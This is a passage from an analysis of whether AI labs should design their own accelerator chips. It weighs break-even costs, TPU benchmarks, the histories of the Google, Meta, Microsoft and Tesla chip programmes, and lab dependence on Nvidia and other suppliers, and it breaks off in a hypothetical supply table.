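The example assumes that both kinds of chip are busy for the same share of the day, which may not hold for an inference-only chip. When fewer people use a chatbot at night, the lab can switch its GPUs to research or training, but not its inference-only chips. If the merchant chips were busy 80% of the time and the custom chips 60%, r would fall by a quarter, from 0.7 to 0.525. The lab would then have to replace 420,000 merchant chips to break even, six times as many as before.

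Breakdowns have the same effect as low demand. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Google prefers to give up some peak speed for chips that fail less often. Merchant chips can be unreliable too. For example, Nvidia's first GB200 racks had many problems with the connections between chips.

Software adds to the development cost and also determines how much work the chip does. Spending another $500 million on software would raise the break-even volume to 105,000. But if better software raised r from 0.7 to 0.8, the lab would save an extra $4,464 for each merchant chip it replaced. A lab replacing 700,000 merchant chips would save an extra $3.1 billion or so, so heavy spending on software can easily pay for itself at a large scale.

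| Change to the illustrative example | Saving per merchant chip replaced | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14,286 | 70,000 |
| Software raises F to $1.5 billion | $14,286 | 105,000 |
| Better software raises r to 0.8 | $18,750 | 53,333 |
| More idle time lowers r to 0.525 | $2,381 | 420,000 |
| New merchant chip does the same work for a third less | −$2,381 | Never |
| New merchant chip does the same work for half the cost | −$10,714 | Never |

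### Evidence from chips in use

The best evidence on real savings concerns Google's TPUs, because Google has developed them for over a decade and outsiders can now test them.

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that an Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200, though its peak speed and memory bandwidth were about 10% lower. A customer renting Ironwood would save less, up to 30%, because Google adds its own margin to Broadcom's.

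Patel and colleagues also estimated how much of Ironwood's peak speed a lab would need to reach in training to match the cost of using a GB300. As a rule of thumb, labs get about 30% of a GPU's advertised peak speed when they train a model. If a GB300 runs at 30%, Google would break even at 15% of Ironwood's peak speed, and Anthropic, which rents, would break even at 19%. Based on their judgement of Anthropic's engineers, they believed Anthropic could reach 40%, which would make its training arithmetic 52% cheaper. At 30%, the saving would be 37%.

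In September 2026, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan published the first outside tests of Ironwood's inference speed on SemiAnalysis' benchmark in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, and divided each chip's estimated hourly cost to a large buyer by the number of tokens it processed.

When each user received 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, 19% less than on the B200 ($0.222) and 34% less than on the B300 ($0.276). At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood processed 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300.

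The published figures also give realistic values for the break-even formula. They imply that Ironwood cost a buyer about 70% as much per hour as a B200. It did 5% more work than the B200 at the slow setting and about 14% less at the faster one, so r was between 0.86 and 1.05. Google itself pays about 60% of the B200's hourly cost. Using the earlier illustrative figures of $1 billion and $50,000, Google would break even at the faster setting after replacing about 65,000 merchant chips. Broadcom now ships enough TPUs to replace that many in less than two weeks.

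Nvidia's chips did better than Ironwood in some comparisons. The main comparison used 8-bit numbers on every chip, but Nvidia's chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which made them cheaper than Ironwood at some loss of quality. Nvidia's GB300 racks can also read prompts on some chips and write answers on others, which Google's software for outside customers did not yet do well. This way, the GB300 did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even when Ibarra and colleagues used Google's own lower cost for Ironwood. At Ironwood's most economical setting, users also waited 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200.

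The speeds were measured, but the hourly costs come from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. Google's engineers also worked on the software for the test. The results are still good evidence that a mature custom chip can do some work for less money than Nvidia's chips, though the exact percentages depend on prices few outsiders have seen.

Reported contracts suggest a smaller saving. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) concludes from them that computing without Nvidia's chips might cost at most 25% less. Renters probably save less than Google does, because the contract price also covers the building and the cloud company's profit. Amazon's Trainium apparently has no public test like the one for Ironwood. Anthropic uses Trainium heavily, but the chips' availability may explain that as much as their cost.

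A lab that can get TPUs should also include them in its comparison. The test figures imply that a buyer pays about $1.21 an hour for an Ironwood that costs Google $1.03, and Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Anthropic would pay $1.60 to rent one. A lab that designed an equally good chip and paid about as much as Google does to make and run it would save 15% compared with buying TPUs and 36% compared with renting them. Even those savings would require the lab to match a team with many more years of experience.

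Jalapeño's costs are less certain because its price is not public. In OpenAI's tests on the two larger models, it did roughly 75% to 85% as much work per chip as a GB300. If Tan is right that its lifetime cost is half that of a GPU, OpenAI saves 33% to 41% on the same work. If its lifetime cost is 70% of a GPU's, the ratio for a buyer of Ironwood compared with the B200, OpenAI saves only 7% to 18%. In either case, OpenAI would still recover $1 billion of development cost within its first million chips if the alternative was a GB300 costing about $50,000 over its life. By 2027, the alternative is more likely to be Rubin, and if Rubin cuts the cost of the same work by a third, the smaller saving disappears.

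### Whether a custom chip has to beat Nvidia's

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive at the time, argued in 2025 that companies would cancel most custom chip projects because there is no point in making a chip that is no better than one they can buy. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that he has since left the post.

The usual argument is that a lab's own chip only has to do the same work for less than Nvidia charges, even if it is no better than Nvidia's. Nvidia charges about four times its production cost. For example, at 100 tokens a second, Ironwood was slower than the B200 but cheaper per token.

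Huang had made a stronger argument in 2024, that rivals' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free. According to Epoch AI's cost breakdown, an owner who got servers for free would still pay the other 40% of the data centre's cost. If those servers did less than 40% as much work as Nvidia's in the same building, with the same power, each unit of work would cost more than it does on Nvidia's. The requirement is stricter for a lab that cannot get enough electricity, because power used by a weak chip is unavailable for a better one. Huang is therefore right about poor chips, but Ironwood and Jalapeño are far better than that.

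Nvidia could also respond by cutting its prices. If it accepted a 60% margin on its servers instead of 75%, their price would fall by 37.5%, and the total cost of computing in Epoch AI's model would fall by 22.5%. That would more than cancel Ironwood's 19% advantage over the B200. Such a cut would be very expensive for Nvidia if it applied to every customer, so a lab has some reason to expect Nvidia to keep most of its margin, but the lab can't count on this for the whole life of a chip programme.

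The harder problem for a lab is keeping up with Nvidia's development. Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion in its latest quarter, but that was only 8% of its revenue, because it spreads the cost over so many chips. A lab has to recover the cost of each new generation from what it saves by using its own chips. Google already has a successor to Ironwood in production, and Tan described it as at least comparable to Rubin. OpenAI is developing a third chip as well as its second. Each new chip will compete with whatever Nvidia is selling when that chip reaches the data centre.

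## Distraction, delay and cancelled chip projects

A chip that saves a lab money can still be a mistake if making it slows the lab's work on its models. Falling six months behind competitors could easily cost more than the chip saves. Critics of in-house chips usually call this "distraction", but the word covers several problems with different warning signs and remedies.

### What distraction would cost a lab

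Only senior people can make some of the decisions in a chip programme, such as how many chips to order and whether to cancel a late design. At Tesla, which designs chips for its cars and robots, Elon Musk told investors in October 2025 that he had been spending almost every weekend with the chip team. If a lab's leaders did the same, their decisions about models and products would be delayed, although outsiders would rarely see the delays. A lab can limit the problem by putting one experienced person in charge of the chip and involving top executives only at a few fixed points, such as tape-out and each large order.

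Hiring chip designers takes few people away from research, because most of them can't train language models. OpenAI's chip team had about 40 people in February 2025, according to Reuters, and several had come from Google's TPU programme. A chip project competes with the developer's other work mainly for engineers who make models run fast on particular hardware. Every new kind of chip gives these engineers more software to write and maintain, and more places to look when something goes wrong.

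Anthropic had this problem in August and September 2025, when it was running Claude on three kinds of chip and three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Two of the faults affected only servers that used TPUs, and Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find all the causes. Faults like these, or new models reaching some chips late, would be signs that a lab is overstretched. The lab can reduce the work by supporting fewer kinds of chip, or by having its models write more of the software, as OpenAI did for Jalapeño.

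Design cost is a fairly minor concern for a large lab. A development cost of $1 billion spread over three years is about 2% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Production is a much larger commitment. If servers with custom chips cost half as much as Nvidia's, Epoch AI's cost model implies that the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI and Broadcom plan for 2027 would cost around $8 billion a year to own and run. A lab that commits to this years ahead may end up with chips it no longer wants. It could order in stages and keep the right to cancel, but suppliers that are short of memory have little reason to offer those terms cheaply.

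Finally, researchers might avoid ideas that run badly on the company's own chip. This harm is the hardest to detect, because there are no results from models a lab never tried. The closest public case involves another company's chip. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

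Nvidia's chips also influence research, since every lab prefers methods that run well on the hardware it has. An in-house chip adds pressure from managers who want to justify what they spent on it. A lab can guard against this by letting researchers train on whatever hardware works best. OpenAI has that protection for now because its Jalapeño chip only does inference, though OpenAI's finished models still need to run well on it.

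No lab has published figures on distraction, delay or cancelled projects from chip development. The best available evidence is the history of four large companies that started designing AI chips before the labs did.

| Programme | Work began | First purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | 2013 | Inference for Google's own services | Most of Google's AI computing; also rented and sold to others |
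| Meta's MTIA | About 2020 | Inference for ranking posts and advertisements | In use, with more than 1 gigawatt committed over the next year |
| Microsoft's Maia | 2019, reportedly | AI work in Microsoft's cloud | In use, with several gigawatts planned from 2027 |
| Tesla's Dojo | 2019 or earlier | Training driving software on video | Closed in August 2025; Tesla plans a redesigned successor |

### Google's TPU

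Google considered making special chips for neural networks as early as 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that needed them could run on spare servers. It changed its mind in 2013, after its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need to double the computing capacity of its data centres.

Google designed and built the first TPU and had it working in data centres within 15 months. The chip did only inference, and the engineers put it on a card that plugged into Google's existing servers to lower the risk of delay. They also knew very well what the chip had to do, because six applications represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres, as they reported in a 2017 paper.

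A version that could also train models followed in 2017. By then Google had its own widely used software for building neural networks, TensorFlow, and could adapt it to the chip. Google also kept buying Nvidia GPUs.

Google has had similar success outside AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that Argos, Google's chip for compressing video, does the work of more than 10 million Intel processors for one video format. YouTube has to compress the enormous amount of video it receives every day, so Google could be confident that Argos would stay in heavy use for years.

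Google's TPU programme clearly succeeded, but outsiders know little about its delays or abandoned designs.

### Meta's MTIA

Meta has had more known failures. It dropped an early inference chip after poor results in a small-scale test, and in 2022 it ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead, according to Dataconomy. It showed its first MTIA chip in 2023 and a second generation in 2024.

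These chips had the limited job of running the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, while Nvidia's GPUs did most of the other AI work. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes ranking and recommendation as the purpose of the whole MTIA family. Even Meta's first training chip, the MTIA 300, is mainly for ranking and recommendation models, according to *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) on the company's engineering blog.

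Meta has since widened its aims. In March 2026 it announced four generations of chips for deployment by the end of 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026). The later ones are mainly for generative AI, and three of the four fit the same racks and network. Meta says that reusing designs reduces the resources needed to develop and deploy each generation, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips*. This is a direct attempt to limit how many engineers the programme needs.

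The third of these chips, the MTIA 450, seems to be going well. *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that on 1 September Meta received its first 12 samples, which performed within 2% to 3% of what simulations had predicted. Engineers immediately ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. Meta still expects months of debugging before it deploys the chip in the first half of 2027.

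Olympus was a more ambitious chip, meant to handle both training and inference. TBPN Digest (2025) reported that Meta had delayed it from late 2027 to the first half of 2028 so that engineers could redesign it to compete with Nvidia's Rubin. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had scrapped Olympus after several development problems, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Accounts differ on the reasons. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, cites an unnamed person who blamed a long development cycle, a very complex design and difficulty controlling power use. Olympus worked more like an Nvidia GPU than Meta's other designs did. That approach makes training software easier to write but the hardware harder to build.

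Meta's own explanation is cost. *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* (杨) quotes Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president of engineering, as saying that paying about 30% more for a chip that does both jobs would be completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. The explanations are compatible, since complex chips are usually expensive.

The earlier break-even example shows why Song's objection makes sense. If the custom chip's lifetime cost rose by 30%, the saving on each merchant chip replaced would fall from $14,286 to $3,571. A company that needs a very large number of inference chips would give up most of its savings so that the same chip could also train models.

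### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft reportedly began work on an AI chip in 2019 and announced its first, Maia 100, in November 2023. The Information reported in June 2025 that none of Microsoft's AI services were running on it. The chip worked, but its designers had started before the boom in language models and had been thinking more about image processing, and the workload had changed by the time the chip was ready.

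According to the same report, the next chip was delayed by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. One cause was that OpenAI, then the main user of Microsoft's AI data centres, asked for new features during the design, which made the chip unstable in simulations. Managers kept the original deadline anyway, and about a fifth of the people on some teams left. Losing engineers mid-design is probably one of the most damaging forms of distraction, because their replacements have to learn an unfinished chip.

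Microsoft released the delayed chip as Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it did 30% more work per dollar than the newest hardware the company already had. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026), Microsoft plans to deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main inference system for its own products. Engineers outside Microsoft have questioned the announcement's headline claim about tokens per watt.

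Microsoft has kept Maia going, but after about seven years it has not yet shown that the chips can work at the scale of the TPU. Microsoft could wait because it was buying huge numbers of Nvidia chips throughout.

### Tesla's Dojo

Dojo was Tesla's computer for training its driving software on video from its cars. Musk first spoke publicly about it in 2019, and Tesla presented Dojo's chip, the D1, in 2021. In an unusual design, Tesla joined 25 chips into one large tile and relied mainly on small, very fast memory inside the chips instead of high-bandwidth memory. Tesla also had to write much of Dojo's software from scratch.

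Tesla began producing Dojo in 2023 but kept expanding its clusters of Nvidia GPUs. In January 2024 Musk called Dojo a long shot worth taking because the payoff could be very high.

Musk closed Tesla's Dojo project in August 2025. Bloomberg reported that the project's leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving and that about 20 engineers had already gone to a new company, DensityAI. Musk said Tesla should not divide its resources between two quite different chip designs. He wanted everyone to work on AI5 and AI6, chips that were mainly for inference in cars and robots but that Tesla could also use for training.

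In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 because the design of AI5 was in good shape. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reported in November that the new training chip will use several smaller pieces of silicon and stacked high-bandwidth memory. Tesla has therefore abandoned the memory design that made the original Dojo distinctive.

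Tesla has also changed its other plans. The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reports, citing two people, that Musk dropped a planned car chip called AI4.5. AI5 taped out in April 2026, but *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Musk saying that cars will stay on the current chip. The first AI5 chips will go to Tesla's humanoid robots and training clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026).

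Tesla has had much more success with its car chips. It has put its own inference chips in its cars since 2019, and millions of cars now carry them. Bannon also helped lead that project, so a lack of skill is not a convincing explanation for Dojo's failure.

### Why some programmes lasted

The clearest difference is the workload. Google, Meta and Tesla's car division each knew what their first successful chip would do and that they would need it in large numbers for years. Maia 100 had no such workload by the time it was ready. Dojo had one, but it was probably too small. Tesla's main training cluster held about 50,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, below the 70,000 needed to break even in the earlier example, so even a good Dojo chip might not have paid for itself.

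Starting with a narrow aim also seems to help. Google and Meta started with inference and attempted training later, whereas Dojo began with training and Olympus was meant to do both. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and researchers keep changing what they run. Google succeeded at training with its second chip, so a company that has already made an inference chip work can go on to build a training chip.

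Software probably mattered almost as much. Google developed TensorFlow and Meta developed PyTorch, now the most common software for building AI models, so both could make their chips work with tools their engineers already used. Models from two other companies ran on the MTIA 450 on the first day, which is a good sign for that chip. Tesla never publicly explained how much Dojo's software contributed to its closure, so this is difficult to judge.

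All four companies bought merchant chips, so doing so doesn't explain why some projects succeeded and others failed, but it does explain why the failures caused so little damage. When Meta's early inference chip disappointed, Meta bought Nvidia GPUs. In the month that Olympus's cancellation was reported, Meta agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs in a deal worth more than $100 billion, according to Dataconomy. A lab that cut its Nvidia orders because it expected its own chip to arrive on time would have nothing to fall back on if the chip was late.

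These are only four programmes, and all four companies were larger and richer than a lab when they began. Google, Meta and Microsoft could pay for a failed chip out of profits from advertising or software. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors. Their one advantage over Tesla is that they already need far more than 70,000 chips. But the way people use language models changes faster than the ranking of advertisements, so a lab's workload is less steady.

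The record probably also makes chip projects look safer than they are, because companies announce new chips and rarely announce cancelled ones. Meta stopped developing its own chips for augmented-reality glasses in 2023, but this became public only in August 2024, through *Meta has abandoned efforts to make custom chips* (Hays, 2024). In June 2026, Korean media reported that Meta had asked Samsung to suspend work on another custom chip, and Farooqui (2026), in *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*, could find no reason for the request. Meta took about seven months after the first report to confirm that it had cancelled Olympus. Projects that ended before outsiders heard of them would not appear in this evidence.

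### Whether a lab should leave chips to others

The general argument against an in-house chip is that a lab should do only what others cannot do for it, so it should spend its leaders' time and its best engineers on models and buy chips from other companies, even if those companies charge a high margin. Nobody else can develop OpenAI's next model, but Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all make good accelerators and compete to supply them. OpenAI's founders already doubted in 2017 that they had the skill to make hardware.

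The distraction argument depends on chip work taking resources away from model development. There is little public evidence that this happens at large companies. Google has trained competitive models on its own chips for years. OpenAI kept releasing frontier models while it designed Jalapeño, although no one can know whether those models would have come sooner without the chip project. Musk was choosing between two chip projects when he closed Dojo, and he kept the other one, so his reason for closing it does little to support the argument.

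Meta's choices in 2026 suggest a more limited version of the argument. The company makes inference chips, which it needs in great numbers, and buys chips for training large models from suppliers that already make good ones. OpenAI has so far done the same.

One reply to the focus argument is that only the lab knows its future models, so only the lab can design the right chip for them. According to 杨, Meta's AI lab tells the MTIA chip team what future models will need. But a lab can also tell a supplier, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, although OpenAI's requests came during the design and delayed the chip. A lab also knows much less about the models it will run in three years than about its next one. And OpenAI's private knowledge may have mattered little to the design of Jalapeño, a fairly general inference chip.

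A better version of this reply is that a lab may not want to tell a supplier about its plans, especially one with competing models, such as Google, and that a supplier with many customers may not give the lab's requests priority. Those are good reasons to want control over a design, but they have more to do with the relationship between the two companies than with any special knowledge the lab has.

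Another reply, with stronger evidence, is that a design partner and a small team keep the burden low. Broadcom's help allowed OpenAI to tape out Jalapeño with a small team. Google and Meta, which have far more chip engineers than OpenAI, also find Broadcom's help worth paying for. Song attributes the efficiency of Meta's chips to Meta's own engineering, but a company can choose which parts of that work to keep in-house.

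A partner cannot remove the other burdens. Meta had experienced partners and still cancelled Olympus, because a partner can turn a design into a working chip but can't ensure that it is the right chip to build. The lab also remains responsible for most of the software and for the orders it has promised.

The risk of distraction is therefore a convincing reason for a lab not to make its own training chip, or any chip it would need only in small numbers. It is a much weaker reason for a lab of OpenAI's size not to make an inference chip, provided the lab hires people who have developed chips before and keeps buying chips from other companies. That could change as the programme grows. OpenAI is already working on its second and third chips, and its engineers will have to maintain software for each generation still in its data centres while they design the next.

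## Dependence on suppliers and bargaining power

A lab that relies on other companies for chips avoids the burdens of a chip programme, but it has to accept its suppliers' prices and delivery dates. This dependence becomes riskier as the lab builds more of its software and data centres around one supplier, which economists call the hold-up problem.

### The hold-up problem

Oliver Williamson gave the standard account of how a buyer becomes dependent on a supplier in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Several firms may compete for the buyer's business at first. The buyer then chooses one and spends money on things that would be worth much less with any other supplier, such as software written for one kind of chip. No contract can cover everything that might happen over ten years, so the two firms will have to bargain again. By then the buyer has few alternatives, so the supplier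 can charge more or deliver late without losing the customer.

Suppose a rival supplier could do the work of one Nvidia chip for $45,000 over the chip's life. A lab with no ties to either company would pay Nvidia at most $45,000. But if a lab has built its software around Nvidia's chips and would need $1 billion of new software to move 100,000 chips' worth of work, switching costs it $10,000 per chip. Nvidia can then charge that lab up to $55,000 per chip before switching saves it money.

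The software needed to switch to a new chip costs about the same however many chips the lab replaces, so for a million chips it would cost only $1,000 per chip. Software is therefore a weaker reason for a frontier lab to stay with Nvidia than it is for a small company. The cost is probably also falling, because AI models can now write much of the code for a new chip. The lab would have more difficulty finding another supplier that can deliver a million chips.

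### Ways to reduce the risk

A long contract fixes the price and quantity in advance, but the lab has to pay even if its demand falls or a better chip appears. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon, for example, total $231 billion. Contracts also leave some questions unsettled, such as who gets chips first when a factory produces fewer than planned.

A second supplier limits what the first can charge, but only if the second has chips to spare. The lab also has to maintain software for both.

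Planning its own chip might get a lab a lower price from its supplier, even if the lab never makes the chip. At about $32,000 per B200, a 5% discount on a million chips would save $1.6 billion, more than the $1 billion a chip might cost to develop. But the supplier has to believe the lab would go through with the plan. A working sample is much more convincing than a job advertisement, and the lab has to spend most of the development cost to produce one.

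The lab could also own its supplier. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), defined ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. A lab that owned a chip company could reserve all of that company's chips for its own data centres. However, the chip company's managers would have less reason to invest effort in their ideas, because the lab could keep the gains. Grossman and Hart concluded that ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more. That favours an independent chip company when most improvements come from its own engineers, and a lab-owned one when the design depends mainly on what the lab knows. Jalapeño is a fairly general inference chip, so it offers little support for lab ownership.

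### The shortage of 2026

In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that its customers' forecasts implied revenue growth of 100% in the fiscal year to January 2028, but that it had supply for only about 70%. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said it expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that year. On those figures, about 15% of demand would go unmet, though customers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to 75%.

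The shortage also affects companies that rent GPUs. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that some customers were renewing leases on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch.

Most of this is ordinary scarcity rather than hold-up, since a new customer with no ties to Nvidia pays the higher rent too. A second supplier is a good defence against hold-up, but in a general shortage that supplier has probably sold all its chips as well. A lab that reserved its supply early is in a much better position during a shortage.

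News reports, such as the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*, presented Anthropic's chip plan as a response to this shortage. But according to that article, Anthropic's own reason was that designing chips and models together would make Claude faster and more efficient at the scale its customers need. Anthropic gave no timetable, but at OpenAI's pace its first chips would arrive about a year after the period Nvidia's forecast covers. They are therefore unlikely to relieve the current shortage, although the plan could help Anthropic in a later one, or in negotiations before then.

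### Using several suppliers

Anthropic's main protection for now is that it can run Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. If one supplier is late or raises its price, Anthropic can put more of its new work on the others. Supporting three kinds of chip has required extra engineering, including the weeks its engineers spent tracing faults across them in 2025.

A second supplier can create a new dependence. Anthropic now relies heavily on Trainium, and the software it wrote for that chip is of little use on other chips. Google supplies Anthropic with TPUs but also competes with it, so Google has a reason to favour its own lab when chips are scarce. A contract can prevent this only for the capacity it covers.

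OpenAI started out much more dependent on Nvidia and has since added AMD, Cerebras and its own chip, with TPUs planned. It has not cut its Nvidia orders to make room for them. Nvidia says OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, more than the 10 gigawatts OpenAI plans with Broadcom. The new suppliers mostly help OpenAI grow faster than it could with Nvidia alone.

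### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

Nvidia has also become one of OpenAI's investors. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent for OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. NVIDIA (2025) announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt was deployed. RTÉ, citing a person close to OpenAI, reported that Nvidia would receive non-voting shares and that OpenAI could spend the cash on Nvidia's chips.

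That deal never became final. In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said there was still no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, Jensen Huang said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares in a wider funding round. Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped* says this replaced the earlier plan, and Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) treats the purchase as complete. Nvidia's statement in August that it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs is consistent with the purchase being complete.

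Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is too small to give it much reason to treat OpenAI better. At the reported valuation of around $830 billion, $30 billion buys less than 4% of the company. If Nvidia charged OpenAI an extra $1 billion and OpenAI's value fell by the same amount, Nvidia would lose less than $40 million on its shares.

A second deal, in August 2026, affects OpenAI's choice of chips more directly. OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of data centres in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts should open by 2028. NVIDIA is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the rest, and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (NVIDIA, 2026).

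Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion of the buildings' value. It pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay.

In return, Nvidia becomes the only supplier of AI chips for at least the first half of the site. In *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, Burke (2026) also interprets the deal as an exchange of credit for exclusivity. DataCenterNews reports that each generation of systems at the site could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, which is $108 billion to $144 billion of gross profit at a 72% gross margin. The exchange seems very good for Nvidia, because one generation could earn it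 more than the guarantee could ever cost.

The deal gives OpenAI a site it might not have been able to finance alone, but it also creates a new hold-up risk. The first phase is more than twice as large as OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, and OpenAI cannot put Jalapeño chips in it. Over 20 years, OpenAI will have to replace the hardware several times, each time with Nvidia's. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Nvidia has acquired one of the most valuable rights of ownership, the right to decide which chips go into the building, without owning the building. The companies may have agreed limits on future prices, but they have not published any.

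### Whether rival chips have won better terms

In November 2025, *TPUv7*, by Patel and colleagues, argued that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia systems without installing any TPUs, because Nvidia was offering labs investment instead of cutting its prices.

The claim was plausible under the $100 billion plan, but it is much weaker now. Nvidia would have invested $10 billion per gigawatt, and it now estimates its revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin, so the investment would have covered 25% to 40% of the bill. The final $30 billion, spread over 12 gigawatts, covers only 6% to 10%. Even that is not really a discount, because OpenAI gave up shares in return and saved money only to the extent that Nvidia overpaid for them.

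The Ohio guarantee is better evidence that rival chips matter to Nvidia. OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chip in June 2026, reports of the guarantee followed in July, and the signed deal excludes rival chips from the first phase. Nvidia would have little reason to ask for exclusivity if it thought OpenAI had no alternative. But Nvidia also guarantees part of the revenue of smaller cloud companies that have no chips of their own, in exchange for a share of what they earn. Nvidia might have supported OpenAI only because OpenAI wanted more chips than it could finance.

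There is no good public evidence of a lower price. According to Eastmoney, Nvidia's managers said in November that all customers pay the same prices and that chips go first to those with finished sites and secure funding. Nvidia has an obvious reason to say this, since every other customer would ask for any discount that became known. Still, its results support the claim. It is raising prices for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027, partly to cover the cost of memory, and expects a gross margin of 72% to 73%. A margin that high would be hard to reconcile with large secret discounts to its biggest customers.

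The evidence on allocation is also weak. Amazon has its own accelerator, Trainium, and Nvidia announced in August that Amazon would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. This suggests that Nvidia does not punish customers for making chips, but Amazon would be a huge customer even without Trainium. On the same call, an analyst asked Huang why Nvidia was funding labs that were designing competing chips. He mentioned no concessions, replying that many such chips do only inference for one cloud or service and that he expected the labs to remain customers for a very long time.

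These results make sense in a shortage. If OpenAI threatened to cancel an order, Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else, so the threat would have little effect. It would be much more effective once supply caught up with demand. Nvidia's managers said in November that future prices might respond to competition. A lab that starts a chip programme mainly for bargaining power is therefore betting that the shortage will end while its chip is still competitive.

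### What an own chip does not remove

A lab with its own chip design no longer has to accept Nvidia's price, but it still depends on TSMC and the same three memory makers as Nvidia. Buying several kinds of chip therefore protects a lab much better against one seller's prices or design faults than against a shortage at TSMC or a memory maker.

Nvidia is a formidable competitor for this capacity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that its purchase commitments have reached $390 billion. Epoch AI estimated that four chip designers, including Nvidia, together spent about $53 billion on components in 2025. The commitments cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a memory maker deciding whether to build a factory has good reason to favour a customer that orders on this scale. In *Securing the Infrastructure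 of Intelligence*, Nvidia says it is also reserving land, power and buildings exclusively for its own systems.

A lab that starts its own chip also becomes dependent on its design partner. Once Broadcom has completed the physical design, switching partners would mean repeating much of that work and losing months. Moving from TSMC to Samsung would also require a new layout, because each foundry has its own manufacturing process. Broadcom takes a risk too, because it cannot sell Jalapeño chips to anyone else if OpenAI cancels. Both sides therefore have a reason to sign firm commitments.

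Anthropic is at the stage where a buyer has the most choice. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, expects that Anthropic's plan for in-house chips could shift orders among the companies that help develop custom chips. Before tape-out, Anthropic should use that competition to settle the price of later generations, its share of any scarce memory, and its right to take the design elsewhere, because it will have less to bargain with afterward.

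A hypothetical order for 100,000 Jalapeño chips shows where a shortage could still stop OpenAI. The quantities below are invented, except for the power requirement of about 1,250 watts per chip, which includes its share of the supporting equipment.

| Step | Capacity OpenAI can get | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the processors | 100,000 | 100,000 processors |
| Memory makers supply the stacks | Enough for 70,000 | 30,000 processors have no memory |
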